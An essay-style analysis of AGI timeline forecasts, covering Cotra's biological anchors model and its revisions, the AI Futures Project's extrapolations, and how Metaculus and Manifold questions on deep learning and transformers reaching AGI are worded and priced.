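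Whether a forecaster averages or multiplies the distributions matters a great deal when the estimates are far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two bell-shaped distributions over orders of magnitude, with medians of 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude each. Averaging them keeps both peaks and gives a 25% probability that 10^31 FLOP is enough. Multiplying them produces a single peak near 3 × 10^34 FLOP and lowers that probability to less than 1%.

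Multiplying distributions is right when they are noisy readings from instruments that both work. But the short-horizon and long-horizon hypotheses are rival accounts of what training will require, at most one of which can be true. Multiplying them gives the highest probability to a compromise that neither makes likely. Readers of Roodman's review made this reply, and it seems correct, since a mixture is the right form when exactly one of several hypotheses is true. A weighted average is also needed to include a p below 100%, because it can give weight to "none", the possibility that all six estimates are too low.

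Roodman's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the multiplication, was for forecasters to ask why the frameworks disagree and whether a single model could reconcile them. He came to favour a model with two levels of training. A network adjusts its parameters within each training run, as an animal learns while it grows up, and researchers search for better designs across many runs, as evolution did. On this view the lifetime and evolution hypotheses describe two parts of one process, so it makes less sense to treat them as rivals.

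### Cotra's revision in 2022

Two years after the report, Cotra moved her own median estimate for TAI from 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and put the probability at 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

Cotra's most important change was to what a model must be able to do to be transformative. She had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She now thought automating most of machine learning research would be enough, since the resulting systems could speed up the remaining work. For example, if human researchers would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, AI that made them ten times faster would reduce that to one year.

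This also made short horizons more plausible. A model that writes code for AI research may not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, because it has plenty of code to learn from and can do work similar to its training data. She added a hypothesis in which training a brain-sized language model takes about as much computation as scaling up GPT-3. Its horizon is about one second, compared with an average of about 32 seconds in her original short-horizon hypothesis.

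She also came to expect profitable AI to attract more research spending, and found that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

Of the seven reasons she listed, roughly in order of importance, the fifth bears most directly on p. Deep learning could have stalled between 2020 and 2022, but it did not. She said this modestly increased her confidence in the premise that something like the methods of 2020 would work with a large but not astronomical amount of computation. She had given that premise 80% and did not provide a new number. The revision therefore shifted weight towards hypotheses that require less computation, but most of the ten-year change came from a lower target and ways to reach it with less computation, and little came from greater confidence that scaling works at all.

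### The error in the growth rates

By 2026, many forecasters thought even 2040 was a late estimate for transformative AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of Cotra's error to her forecast of effective compute, which Alexander says grew 10.7-fold a year rather than the 3.6-fold she expected. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about 200% more efficient.

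Her main source was a 2020 study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that a network from 2019 could match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, with 44 times less computation, so the requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers cannot directly optimise for a task that no model can yet do. This adjustment accounts for only part of the error, since even without it the study implies progress of about 1.7-fold a year, well short of threefold. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest gains, while progress at the frontier was faster.

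He probably overstates the growth rate Cotra expected. At 3.6-fold a year, it takes about 22 years to get from 10^23 FLOP to 10^35, the amount she gave about even odds of being enough, which would put her median near 2042. Her actual median of 2052 implies growth of about 2.4-fold a year. At 10.7-fold, compute would reach 10^35 FLOP in less than 12 years, around 2032. This rough calculation assumes a constant growth rate, but it shows that the date can move by twenty years without any change in the weights.

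Alexander relies on a rerun of a later model by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson estimated that AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. He then simulated how AI would speed up research as it took over more of the work, which makes AGI arrive sooner. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he kept Cotra's method for estimating how much computation AGI requires.

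In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox raised the growth of effective compute in Davidson's model from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, using Epoch AI's data, and lowered the amount required for AGI from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. He based the lower requirement on his judgement that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and on Davidson's assumption that automating everything takes six orders of magnitude more compute than automating 1%.

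| Growth in effective compute | Requirement for AGI | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.5-fold a year | 10^36 FLOP | About 2040 |
| About 12-fold a year | 10^36 FLOP | Late 2034 |
| About 2.5-fold a year | 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 2032 |
| About 12-fold a year | 2 × 10^32 FLOP | Late 2028 |

After allowing for slower future growth and a range of scenarios, Crox arrived at a mean of 2030. He attributes about half of the change to Epoch AI's numbers and the other half to the lower requirement, which he calls the more debatable of the two. Alexander, however, presents the date as the result of putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model.

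The 10% weight on "none" contributed almost nothing to the error. Cotra's model gives about a 46% probability of transformative AI by 2050. If she had shared that 10% among the other hypotheses, the probability would have been 51% at most, and her median would have been two or three years earlier.

Crox's result also doesn't show that p is high. Each of his runs assumes that a fixed amount of effective compute is enough for AGI, which amounts to setting p at 100%. Even the scenario he likens to deep learning hitting a wall reaches full automation around 2035. Growth in effective compute is relevant mainly to the affordability claim. It would have been just as fast over the past six years if current methods were going to stall just short of TAI.

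Two less famous critics came closer to the actual mistake. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, complained that Cotra's conclusion depended on one or two inputs, and noted in passing how little work had gone into the algorithms input. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data and predicted faster algorithmic progress. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of distributions for its core inputs.

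Alexander also thinks events have ruled out the short-horizon hypothesis, because AI can already do tasks that take people hours and TAI has not arrived. This confuses the length of the tasks a finished model can complete with Cotra's horizon, which concerns feedback during training. The short-horizon hypothesis has a median of 10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the largest training runs of 2026 would be equivalent to only about 10^29 FLOP, so TAI's absence is weak evidence against the hypothesis. It is stronger evidence against the lifetime hypothesis, whose median is 10^28 FLOP.

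### Yudkowsky's either-or

Alexander gives Yudkowsky credit for a different argument, that TAI would come sooner than Cotra thought, either because deep learning would pay off early or because something would replace it first. He judges that the first of these came true. Since TAI has not arrived, he can only mean that deep learning is on course to pay off early. No replacement has appeared, and Alexander reports that the scaling laws have mostly held. This counts against Yudkowsky's expectation that the GPT design would level off soon after GPT-3, though developers have since changed their methods too much to have tested the exact design he described.

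Yudkowsky wrote that even a modest advance within deep learning would upset Cotra's calculation if it made costs fall by more than half every two years. He gave the example of a better mixture of experts, a technique that trains smaller networks separately and combines them. At threefold a year, costs fall ninefold in two years, rather than twofold. Changes of method therefore did upset the forecast, as he had said they would, but they were small enough to count as incremental progress.

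His either-or argument also predicts early TAI whatever the value of p, because either deep learning produces it soon or researchers soon find another method that does. Evidence that TAI is coming early therefore supports the argument but doesn't help to estimate p.

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), citing the thirty-year median as an example of badly derived timelines that had influenced funding. One reply said it was not obvious that Cotra's timelines had aged worse than Yudkowsky's. The two are hard to compare because in 2021 Yudkowsky declined to name a median and said only that his behaviour seemed to imply one well before 2050. He had also offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though *Biological Anchors* describes the bet as not entirely serious.

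## Forecasts with separate branches, and forecasts without them

Cotra's forecast gives a separate 10% weight to the possibility that none of her hypotheses is right, and includes a rule for what happens in that case. Some other forecasters give a probability that current methods will fail but no dates to go with it. Others leave the possibility out of their calculations and adjust the results by hand.

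### Patel's 70% and 30%

In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put 70% on scaling, algorithmic progress and better hardware reaching AGI by 2040. He put the other 30% on the sceptics' view that neither language models nor anything even roughly like them will get there. Most of the essay is a debate between two invented characters, a believer and a sceptic, but these numbers are Patel's own.

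The debate is largely about data. The sceptic starts from an estimate that an AI able to write a scientific paper would take about 10^35 FLOP to train, nine orders of magnitude more than the largest models of 2023. The training data has to grow with the network, so developers would have about 100,000 times less data than they need. They could have models generate their own data, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did by playing against itself. But a new piece of reasoning lacks the clear win or loss that ends a game of Go, and searching through possible lines of thought would take still more computation.

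The believer replies that a model only has to be better at judging reasoning than at producing it. Once it solves a hard problem one time in a hundred, developers can reward that one success. The success rate then rises until the model can sometimes solve harder problems.

Patel thought it "pretty clear" that some amount of scaling could produce transformative AI. He was unsure whether developers could get there in practice, and above all whether self-generated data would work. If it didn't, he expected models to fall far short of what the scaling curves imply is possible in principle. He therefore counted self-generated data as a current method, though nobody had publicly shown that it worked at scale. Someone who counted only the methods that already worked in 2023 would have given a lower probability on the same evidence.

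In the two-branch formula, Patel's 70% is p multiplied by F_suffices(2040), the chance that AGI arrives by 2040 if current methods are enough. Since his two numbers add up to 100%, a literal reading makes p 70% and F_suffices(2040) 100%. That rules out a future in which the methods are enough but AGI takes until 2045, perhaps because the chips cost too much, which Patel probably didn't intend. If he would have counted such futures in the 30%, his p was higher than 70%. With a p of 80%, F_suffices(2040) would be 87.5%, and with a p of 90% it would be about 78%.

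Patel gives no arrival date for the 30% branch, in which scaling fails. He says only that the path to AGI would then look much longer and less tractable. His total probability of AGI by 2040 is therefore at least 70%. It would be 76% if a new idea had a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2040 in that branch. His numbers also don't give a median, because he doesn't say how the 70% is spread over the years before 2040.

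### Other stated probabilities

Few forecasters have put a number on the branch itself, and the numbers that exist answer different questions.

| Forecaster | Proposition | Probability | Timeline if true | Timeline if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | The algorithms of 2020 could produce TAI with no more computation than her evolution hypothesis allows | 90% | Median of 2052 for the forecast as a whole | No TAI before 2100 |
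| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Twelve more orders of magnitude of computation would have been enough for TAI | 90% | Within five years of getting the computation | – |
| Patel, 2023 | Scaling, algorithmic progress and hardware reach AGI by 2040 | 70% | By 2040 | Much longer, with no date |
| Byrnes, 2025 | Language models become AGI | No number, but he thinks they never will | – | Median somewhat later than 2032 |

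Patel's 70% is not necessarily more sceptical than the two figures of 90%, because only the 70% includes a deadline. Cotra's model gives about a 46% chance of TAI by 2050, so Patel was far more optimistic than she was about what current methods would achieve by a given date. Kokotajlo's figure assumes that researchers already have the computation, so it doesn't estimate when they could afford it.

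Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the algorithms of the brain, does not expect language models to become AGI, but he does not expect AGI to be far off. In an online exchange, he disputed the claim that a new paradigm was extremely unlikely to get from its first papers to AGI within seven years, noting that language models had gone from a paper or two in 2018 to passing doctoral qualifying exams seven years later. He would start from roughly even odds that a new paradigm would take seven years or less. The example is suggestive at best, since language models progressed a great deal in those seven years but did not reach AGI.

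Patel and Byrnes therefore disagree about what follows if language models fail. Patel expects a long wait, while Byrnes's median is earlier than Cotra's, even though Cotra gave deep learning a 90% chance of being enough. A low p alone is not a reason to expect AGI late. Someone who rules out deep learning and concludes that AGI by the early 2040s is nearly impossible also needs to argue that no other method will replace deep learning by then.

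### A forecast that extrapolates trends

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI surpasses the best people at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. Its current model, last updated in August 2026, has no input for the probability that deep learning is enough.

The model's main milestone on the way to AGI is an "automated coder". An AI company has one when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires by extrapolating a measure of what AI can already do, then project when effective compute will reach that level. The first version, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and colleagues, used a single measure, and the AI Futures Project added two more in the August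 update.

The original measure is the time horizon, devised by the evaluation group METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of coding task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In episode 50 of Filan's podcast *AXRP* (2026), Lifland explains that the forecast depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon takes as much progress as the last. In the model published with *AI 2027*, he gave a 45% probability to doublings taking equal amounts of progress, 45% to their getting easier and 10% to their getting harder. He now puts about 90% on their getting easier. Kokotajlo adds that it is also unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, and wonders whether a month would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be a hundred years.

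The measure the forecasters now trust most is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In a simplified version of the calculation, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. The automated coder would then arrive around May 2028.

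This result doesn't depend much on today's uplift. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for it is 1.04, from a METR study. From that value, the excess would need almost nine doublings, which would move the date to spring 2030. But if uplift levelled off at 5, the automated coder would never arrive, and none of the three numbers can represent that possibility.

The last measure is revenue. The forecasters fitted a curve relating AI capabilities to the leading developer's annual revenue, then guessed how much that company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used medians of five- to sevenfold.

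Each forecaster weights the three measures, and the model combines the results in a mixture distribution. Cotra's model has the same mathematical form, but its branches are competing hypotheses about how much computation TAI requires, while the three measures here all track the same progress. If deep learning stalled before producing an automated coder, all three would be wrong.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three measures gave almost the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. Their agreement is some evidence that none of them is badly misleading, but much weaker evidence that the trends will continue, because all three measure the same AI systems and rely on the same projection of effective compute.

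### Where the model assumes that AI will get there

The full model represents the share of coding tasks that AI can automate as an S-shaped curve. The forecasters set its ceiling above 100%, so the curve always passes 100% at some level of effective compute. They think AI will eventually be able to do all important tasks, so they consider a ceiling of exactly 100% unrealistic, since people would then always be better at some.

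Lifland argues similarly that the time horizon must eventually become infinite, because at some point an AI will outperform the best people at tasks of any length. A horizon that keeps doubling at a steady rate would always remain finite.

Both arguments are plausible as claims about AI in general, but someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm can accept them and still deny that they apply to the trend in today's models. A forecaster who draws a single curve from today's systems to an automated coder has to assume either that current methods are enough or that the methods that replace them will continue the same curve.

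The model can still produce late dates. With Lifland's inputs in December 2025, its median for the automated coder was late 2030 and its 90th percentile was 2062. He and his colleagues run many simulations with different inputs. In some, progress is slow and the automated coder takes decades, especially because investment and hiring cannot keep growing at their current rates. None of these simulations includes a period in which progress stops until somebody finds a missing idea.

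A commenter on the December model argued that recent progress was partly temporary, because companies had scaled up reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, from a very low base. The commenter cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a millionfold increase had at most doubled the total cost of training, but that another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by a million. One of the modellers replied that the uncertainty in the current doubling time already accounted for this. A model without branches can represent the argument that a method is running out only as a slower rate of progress.

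### Adjusting the results by hand

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* asks whether the current paradigm can scale to AGI, or whether it lacks something such as original thinking or the ability to keep learning. It leaves each forecaster to answer by intuition after weighing the arguments. The forecasters consider this judgement essential, and they use it to adjust the model's results when forming their published views.

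| Forecaster | What the forecast is for | Model | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Median date for an automated coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | 90th percentile for an automated coder | 2062 | 2085 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Median date for an automated coder | 2029 | 2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
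| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder by January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% |

Kokotajlo also widened his distribution in December, leaving a 6% chance that there is still no AGI in 2050. By August he trusted the model enough that he moved its date for the automated coder only one month earlier.

Halstead thought the model was too confident. He listed several things it leaves out, some of which could make the automated coder arrive sooner, and said that other "unknown unknowns" should make the median later. His cuts can be expressed as a separate branch in which the model doesn't apply and no automated coder arrives by 2035. The cut from 70% to 60% implies a probability of about 14% for this branch, and the cut from 90% to 80% implies about 11%. These are close to Cotra's 10% for "none". If a new paradigm had a 30% chance of producing an automated coder by 2035 in that branch, the second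 cut would imply about 17%.

Halstead does not say that he had a branch in mind, and his rounded numbers, two cuts of ten points, don't show whether he did. He might instead expect the same progress to take a couple of years longer. The two explanations would lead to different forecasts later on, because a delayed forecast eventually catches up with the original, while a branch in which the methods fail keeps the probability down until something new arrives.

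Lifland's experience shows that a hand adjustment can mix doubts about a model with doubts about whether current methods are enough. The *AI 2027* model gave December 2028 as the median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone. He chose 2030 to allow for unknown limitations, and now thinks that looks more accurate. But the model's main error was to overestimate how much AI would speed up AI research, partly because it neglected diminishing returns, which had nothing to do with deep learning failing. Lifland says the new model needs a smaller adjustment because he and his colleagues have tested it better. Better testing is a good reason to worry less about mistakes in the equations, but it isn't evidence about whether current methods are enough.

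The AI Futures Project's August update also assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no political delay, such as a government stepping in to slow it. Previously, some of the forecasters had assumed this and others had not. To estimate the probability that an automated coder will actually exist by 2030, a reader has to reduce the forecast probability further to account for such delays.

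### The reply to people who expect a paradigm shift

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo says he has been "very unimpressed" by discussion of the current paradigm's limits, because deep learning has overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. He finds two of the remaining ones plausible: today's models may not learn continually from experience, and they need far more data than people do. He wouldn't be surprised if models have come only a small part of the way to human level on either.

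He doubts, however, that AI has to overcome these limits before it can automate AI research. Much larger versions of current systems, trained on more varied and much longer tasks, might do all or nearly all of that work. Developers could compensate for inefficient learning by training on the experience of every deployed copy, and for the lack of continual learning by updating the models regularly. He expects the missing paradigm shifts to follow soon after AI has greatly accelerated research.

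If he is right, current methods only have to be enough for automated AI research, which is an easier target than AGI. Many people who doubt that language models can reach AGI could accept a fairly high p for that target. The argument also implies that F_new rises steeply once research is automated.

Kokotajlo's argument is weakest at the step from faster research to a new paradigm. In the model, coding is only part of AI research. The rest is mainly "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Lifland told Filan that even unlimited coding labour might speed up research only about fifteenfold, because computing power for experiments and the quality of ideas would still limit progress. The model assumes that AI's research taste improves steadily with effective compute. If finding a new paradigm takes an ability that current methods do not provide, automated coders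 would help researchers test ideas faster, but people would still have to come up with the right one. And if deep learning stalls before it can automate research, the argument gives no reason to expect a replacement soon.

### When leaving out the branch matters

The two-branch formula can be rearranged to show how much a forecaster loses by leaving out the second branch:

F(t) = F_suffices(t) − (1 − p) · [F_suffices(t) − F_new(t)]

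A forecast that assumes current methods are enough gives the probability of AGI for that branch only. Its error is the probability that current methods are not enough, multiplied by the gap between the two branches' probabilities of AGI. Suppose there is a 70% chance that current methods are enough, and a 90% chance that AGI arrives by 2040 if they are. If the chance is only 10% when AGI needs a new paradigm, the overall probability is 66%, so the 90% forecast is 24 percentage points too high. If the chance with a new paradigm is 70%, the overall probability is 84% and the forecast is only six points too high.

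A forecaster who is unsure that deep learning will work can therefore still defend leaving out the branch if they believe a replacement would arrive quickly. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that if scaling stalled, companies would spend a few months trying ideas they already had and then continue from where they left off. Patel's essay implies the opposite, since he expects a much longer path if scaling fails. They disagree about F_new, so a better estimate of p would not resolve the disagreement.

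Stating a branch makes this kind of disagreement visible, but the numbers can look more informative than they are. Patel's 30% is hard to test before 2040 because it comes without dates. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are easier to check along the way. In August 2026, its forecasters judged that progress had been about 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Such checks show whether the trend is holding but can't reveal a limit it hasn't reached yet.

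The extrapolations also rest on judgement. Filan suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well but have the time horizon reach infinity in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland called this "an unavoidable problem currently" and thinks it will remain one until forecasters agree on which trend to extrapolate and what level on that trend would count as an automated coder.

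Kokotajlo has considered including new paradigms in the extrapolation itself, by giving them some chance each year of changing the slope of the time-horizon trend. A forecaster who did this would have to say how often new paradigms arrive and how much difference they make. These assumptions are now implicit in the shape of the curve and in later adjustments to it.

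## What forecasting platforms and surveys ask about the methods behind AGI

Individual forecasters choose their own definitions, which makes their probabilities hard to compare. Probabilities from forecasting platforms should be easier to compare, since everyone answers the same written question and someone eventually has to decide who was right. Metaculus users enter probabilities, and the site scores them once the outcome is clear. Manifold users buy and sell shares in "yes" and "no" with play money called mana, and the price serves as the probability. Both sites have questions about which methods will produce AGI, and the answers range from 7% to 95%, with much of that spread due to how the questions are worded.

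### Deep learning and transformers on Metaculus

The 95% comes from Matthew_Barnett's question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* By October 2024, 267 forecasters had answered it, with a median of 95% and a mean of 84.8%. A month later, the median was unchanged and the mean was 85.1%.

Metaculus displays the median, which doesn't show that a group of forecasters is doubtful. If seven-eighths of forecasters averaged 95%, the rest must have averaged about 13%.

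Deep learning is also a very wide category that includes the transformer, most of its likely successors and the alternatives to language models that LeCun favours. Alexander's reason for confidence in this broad category, given in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, is that the human brain is a neural network and deep learning seems a reasonable way to reproduce its learning on computers. A forecaster could accept this as a reason to expect some deep network to reach AGI, answer 95%, and still think that the methods of 2024 were far from enough.

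Two narrower Metaculus questions have deadlines. *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art for language* (2020), which opened in July 2020 and closed on 1 December 2025, is about language modelling in December 2025. *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024), which opened in May 2024 and resolves on 2 January 2027, is about most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027.

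| Will transformers lead? | September 2024 | Earlier in 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In December 2025 | 85% (61 forecasters) | 90% (65) | 94% (66) |
| On 1 January 2027 | 72% (13 forecasters) | 92% | 98% (19) |

Both probabilities should rise as the deadline approaches, because there is less time for a rival to appear. In September 2024 the second question had a little over two years left, so 72% implies that transformers had roughly a 13% chance per year of losing their lead. At that rate, time alone would have raised the probability to about 85% by November 2025. It was 98%, so the forecasters had also become more confident in transformers.

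With only weeks to go on the first question, forecasters still gave a 6% chance that transformers would not be in the lead, though hardly any of them can have expected a new architecture to take over language modelling that month. They may have been unsure how the question would treat hybrids, or some may not have updated old predictions. Forecasters also gave transformers a better chance of leading in January 2027 than in December 2025. The wordings and the groups of forecasters differ slightly, and differences of a few percentage points on questions like these are weak evidence.

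The answer for December 2025 was almost certainly yes. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a March 2026 blog post by Dubach, reports that Fichtl and colleagues found no non-transformers among the top ten models on any major benchmark.

Neither question is about AGI. Transformers could lead language modelling for another decade without producing AGI. A rival architecture could also overtake them because it is cheaper to run, which wouldn't show whether transformers would have been enough for it.

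### Transformers and language models on Manifold

Manifold's market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 51% on 1 February 2026 and at 44% three weeks later.

Its creator wrote unusually careful rules for what counts as a transformer. A transformer moves information between the words of a text through "attention", which lets the network's representation of one word draw directly on the others. A model counts if attention accounts for more than half of the parameters in the layers that move this information. Mixtures of experts count if the experts use attention. Networks that mainly use another method do not count, including state-space models such as Mamba, which carry a running summary forward through the text. If the first AGI is made of several models, the rules apply to the one that does most of the reasoning and planning. If nobody outside the company can tell what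 the architecture is, the developer's description determines the answer.

These rules matter because developers are already building hybrids. In a comment on Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, a trader pointed to Nemotron-H, a model in which NVIDIA replaced 92% of the attention layers with Mamba blocks. According to the trader, it matched the accuracy of leading transformers on several benchmarks and ran three times as fast. If a scaled-up Nemotron-H became the first AGI, the transformer question would probably resolve no, while the deep learning question on Metaculus would resolve yes. The change in architecture would make little difference to a forecast based on trends in computing power.

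Another market shows the effect of category width within a single question. The prompt for Manifold's *Are Transformers "the last technology to do all of ML" (before AGI)?* was a disagreement between two prominent researchers. Jerry Tworek, who ran OpenAI's reasoning team, said that transformers were "pretty clearly not" the last technology. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, perhaps in continual learning or memory, but thinks that large foundation models will be a key part of it. In May 2026, traders divided the possibilities as follows:

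| What AGI takes | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers, scaled up | 7% | 7% |
| Breakthroughs that add to transformers | 50% | 57% |
| A large foundation model of another kind, such as Mamba | 5% | 62% |
| A paradigm shift, such as JEPA | 38% | 100% |

JEPA, LeCun's proposed architecture, learns to predict abstract representations of the world instead of the next word. It is itself a deep network, so the share for deep learning is above 62% and could be close to 100%. The traders' probability that "current methods" are enough could therefore be 7%, 57% or above 62%, depending on which methods count. Only nine people had traded, so the individual numbers are weak evidence.

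Two other markets are about language models. The first, Manifold's *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?*, is close to the possibility claim. It resolves yes if there is some architecture that is unambiguously both a large language model and an AGI, and that people could train and run with all the computing power that existed in the world when the market opened. A system that took a thousand years to answer a question would not count. The price was 61% in September 2024, 48% that December, 75% by April 2025, and 74% in June 2025, when the market had 98 traders.

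Several traders complained that this market could never resolve no. One working example is enough for a yes, but a no requires broad agreement that every possible language model would fail, including those nobody has tried. Others could not tell whether an agent that uses a language model for its thinking, but has a separately programmed memory and control loop, would unambiguously count as a language model.

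The second market, Manifold's *Will tweaking current Large Language Models (LLMs) lead us to...*, is on whether refining existing models will produce AGI. In May 2026 it stood at 19%, with 27 traders. Its listed end date is 2030, but the creator promises to extend it as needed, so the low probability does not necessarily reflect a deadline. The standard for AGI isn't especially demanding either, since the system must only reason about as well as an average adult and pass a recognised test. The difference from the first market's 74% probably has more to do with the word "tweaking". The market resolves no if AGI requires a technology outside the current language-model framework, or if researchers come to agree that refining existing models will not be enough. Someone who expects AGI to come from a language model plus one important new idea could reasonably bet yes on the first market and no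 on the second.

### A gap that definitions don't explain

Deep learning is a broader category than transformers, which could explain the whole difference between 95% for deep learning and 51% for transformers. A forecaster would give both numbers if they thought there was a 44% chance that the first AGI will be a deep network other than a transformer. But the two sites can also differ by about that much on nearly the same question.

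The machine learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will hold the lead in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. The bet is nearly the same as the second Metaculus question above, and "Transformer-like" is if anything the wider category. In August 2025, 126 traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* gave a Transformer-like model a 56% chance of holding the lead. Forecasters on the Metaculus question gave 92% at one point that year and 98% in November.

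Some of those traders may have worried about hybrids, since one asked in the comments how Jamba, a mixture of transformer and Mamba layers, would count. The Metaculus figure also came from only 19 people. Since forecasts of the same proposition differed by around forty points, definitions may not explain all of the difference between 95% and 51%.

### Questions that count only futures with AGI

If there is no AGI by 2049, Manifold's question about the first transformer AGI resolves as "N/A", which cancels the bets. Traders can therefore ignore every future in which AGI comes later or never. They are estimating the probability of current methods given that AGI arrives by the deadline, T. In terms of the two-branch formula, this is:

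P(current methods | AGI by T) = p · F_suffices(T) / [p · F_suffices(T) + (1 − p) · F_new(T)]

Suppose a trader's p is 70%. She thinks AGI has a 95% chance of arriving by the deadline if current methods are enough, and a 40% chance if it needs a new paradigm. Out of a thousand equally likely futures, 665 have AGI from current methods by the deadline and 120 have AGI from a new paradigm. The other 215 don't count because they have no AGI by then. She should answer 665/785, or about 85%, which is 15 points higher than her p.

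The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Her odds on current methods start at 70 to 30, and conditioning on AGI arriving by the deadline T multiplies them by F_suffices(T)/F_new(T), here 95/40. The answer overstates p whenever AGI is more likely to arrive by then with current methods than without them.

A near deadline can make the effect much larger. If the two chances of arrival were 40% and 2%, a trader with the same p of 70% should answer 98%. If there is no deadline and AGI is certain to arrive eventually in both branches, the formula gives p.

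A reader can also work backwards from an answer to p. With arrival chances of 95% and 40%, an answer of 95% corresponds to a p of 89%, and an answer of 51% to a p of only 30%. The second correction may be too large for transformers. If they fell short, the replacement might be another deep network that researchers are already testing, and it could arrive almost as soon. The two arrival chances would then be similar and the correction small.

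In all these cases p has to be the route claim, because the traders are betting on what actually produces the first AGI.

Other markets count futures without AGI as a "no" for current methods. Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?* resolves "no" if there is no robotic AGI by 2100. Under that rule, the trader in the example should answer 66.5% instead of 85%, because the 215 futures without AGI count as "no". The Manifold market, which had only eight traders, stood at 31%, even though its creator defined "transformer-like" broadly, allowing extra memory, recurrent connections and other kinds of layer alongside attention. If the traders thought robotic AGI had an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, their 31% would imply a 39% chance that it will be transformer-like, given that it arrives.

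### Small markets and late rewards

A single person can move these prices a long way. In Manifold's market on whether language models can reach AGI, one purchase of 500 mana, half the amount the site gives new users, moved the price from 40% to 65%. Other traders have little reason to correct such a jump when the bet pays out decades from now.

Suppose a trader gives a proposition a 70% chance, expects it to resolve in 20 years, and could otherwise make her mana grow by 5% a year. A share certain to pay 100 mana in 20 years is worth about 38 to her today, so she should pay no more than 26 for a "yes" share and no more than 11 for a "no" share. At any price between 26% and 89%, she has no financial reason to trade. Loans or interest from the platform would narrow this range, but the price could still be far from 70% without giving her a reason to trade.

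When the reward also depends on how AGI turns out, traders have incentives unrelated to what language models can do. The creator of the language-model market warned traders about two resulting biases. People who expect AGI to kill everyone have less use for mana in futures where language models lead to AGI, so they will pay less for "yes". People who don't expect this may prefer "yes" because it would probably pay out sooner.

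In July 2025, Manifold's market *Will the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) be a large language model (LLM)?* had seven traders and gave a 41% probability. The creator had promised to decide whether a system counted as a superintelligence, and a commenter replied that the creator would be dead by then.

Metaculus avoids some of these problems because forecasters don't have to lock up money, but they still won't get a score on Barnett's question until AGI exists. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note that Metaculus has a strong record on resolved questions, but that accuracy on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented events. They also warn that people with a financial stake in AI may try to move markets with little trading to influence opinion.

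Questions that resolve sooner give forecasters better incentives, but they don't directly measure whether current methods can reach AGI. In February 2026, 25 traders on Manifold's *Will scaling transformers lead to a 60% score on ARC-AGI-2?* gave a 98% chance that a plain transformer would reach that score by 2030. ARC-AGI-2 is a test of abstract puzzles, and the market's rules exclude models with added tree search or symbolic logic. Someone who thinks transformers will never reach AGI could easily agree with the 98% estimate.

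The market on a major new architecture by the end of 2026 has a similar limitation. It stood at 27% in April, with 20 traders. Its creator said that continual learning would not count by itself because it is a way of learning rather than an architecture. Hassabis lists continual learning among the breakthroughs that AGI may need, so the market could resolve "no" even if one of those breakthroughs arrived.

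### What researchers told the AAAI

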